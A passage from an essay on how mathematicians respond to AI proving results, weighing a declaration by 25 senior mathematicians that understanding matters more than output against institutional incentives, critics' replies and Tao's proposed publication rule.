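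The profession's conduct does not clearly support the declaration either. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding matters more than results but points out that mathematical institutions have always rewarded output. Departments count papers and citations, and postdocs' careers depend on their publication lists. Doğan finds it strange to build such institutions for decades and then blame machines for being efficient at what the institutions reward. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since people can find a proved truth useful without understanding the proof.

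AI now competes with the medallists at the activity that made many of them famous, which also gives them a motive to decide that something else was always the point. This motive might well explain their view, but Thurston's essay and the grant proposals count against that explanation, because the people who wrote them faced no such competition.

Senior voices dominated in this case almost by definition. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, lists many other possible purposes, such as posing good conjectures, making mathematics joyful to study, and creating tools that serve everyday people and promote justice. It argues that mathematicians have let those who complete the last step of a major problem judge the importance of all these aims. If so, the 25 signatories owed their authority to the same proxy they were demoting. Tao regretted that they had not had time to consult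 more widely. Thousands of mathematicians added their names within days, which shows broad support, but they were responding to a finished text. Asking them separately beforehand what mathematics was for might have produced more of the answers on the guide's list.

Mathematicians' next actions will be better evidence than the signatures. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Journals that adopted this rule would have to reject even correct solutions to famous problems if their authors couldn't explain them. A department could go further and hire the person who made sense of a proof over the person whose model found it first.
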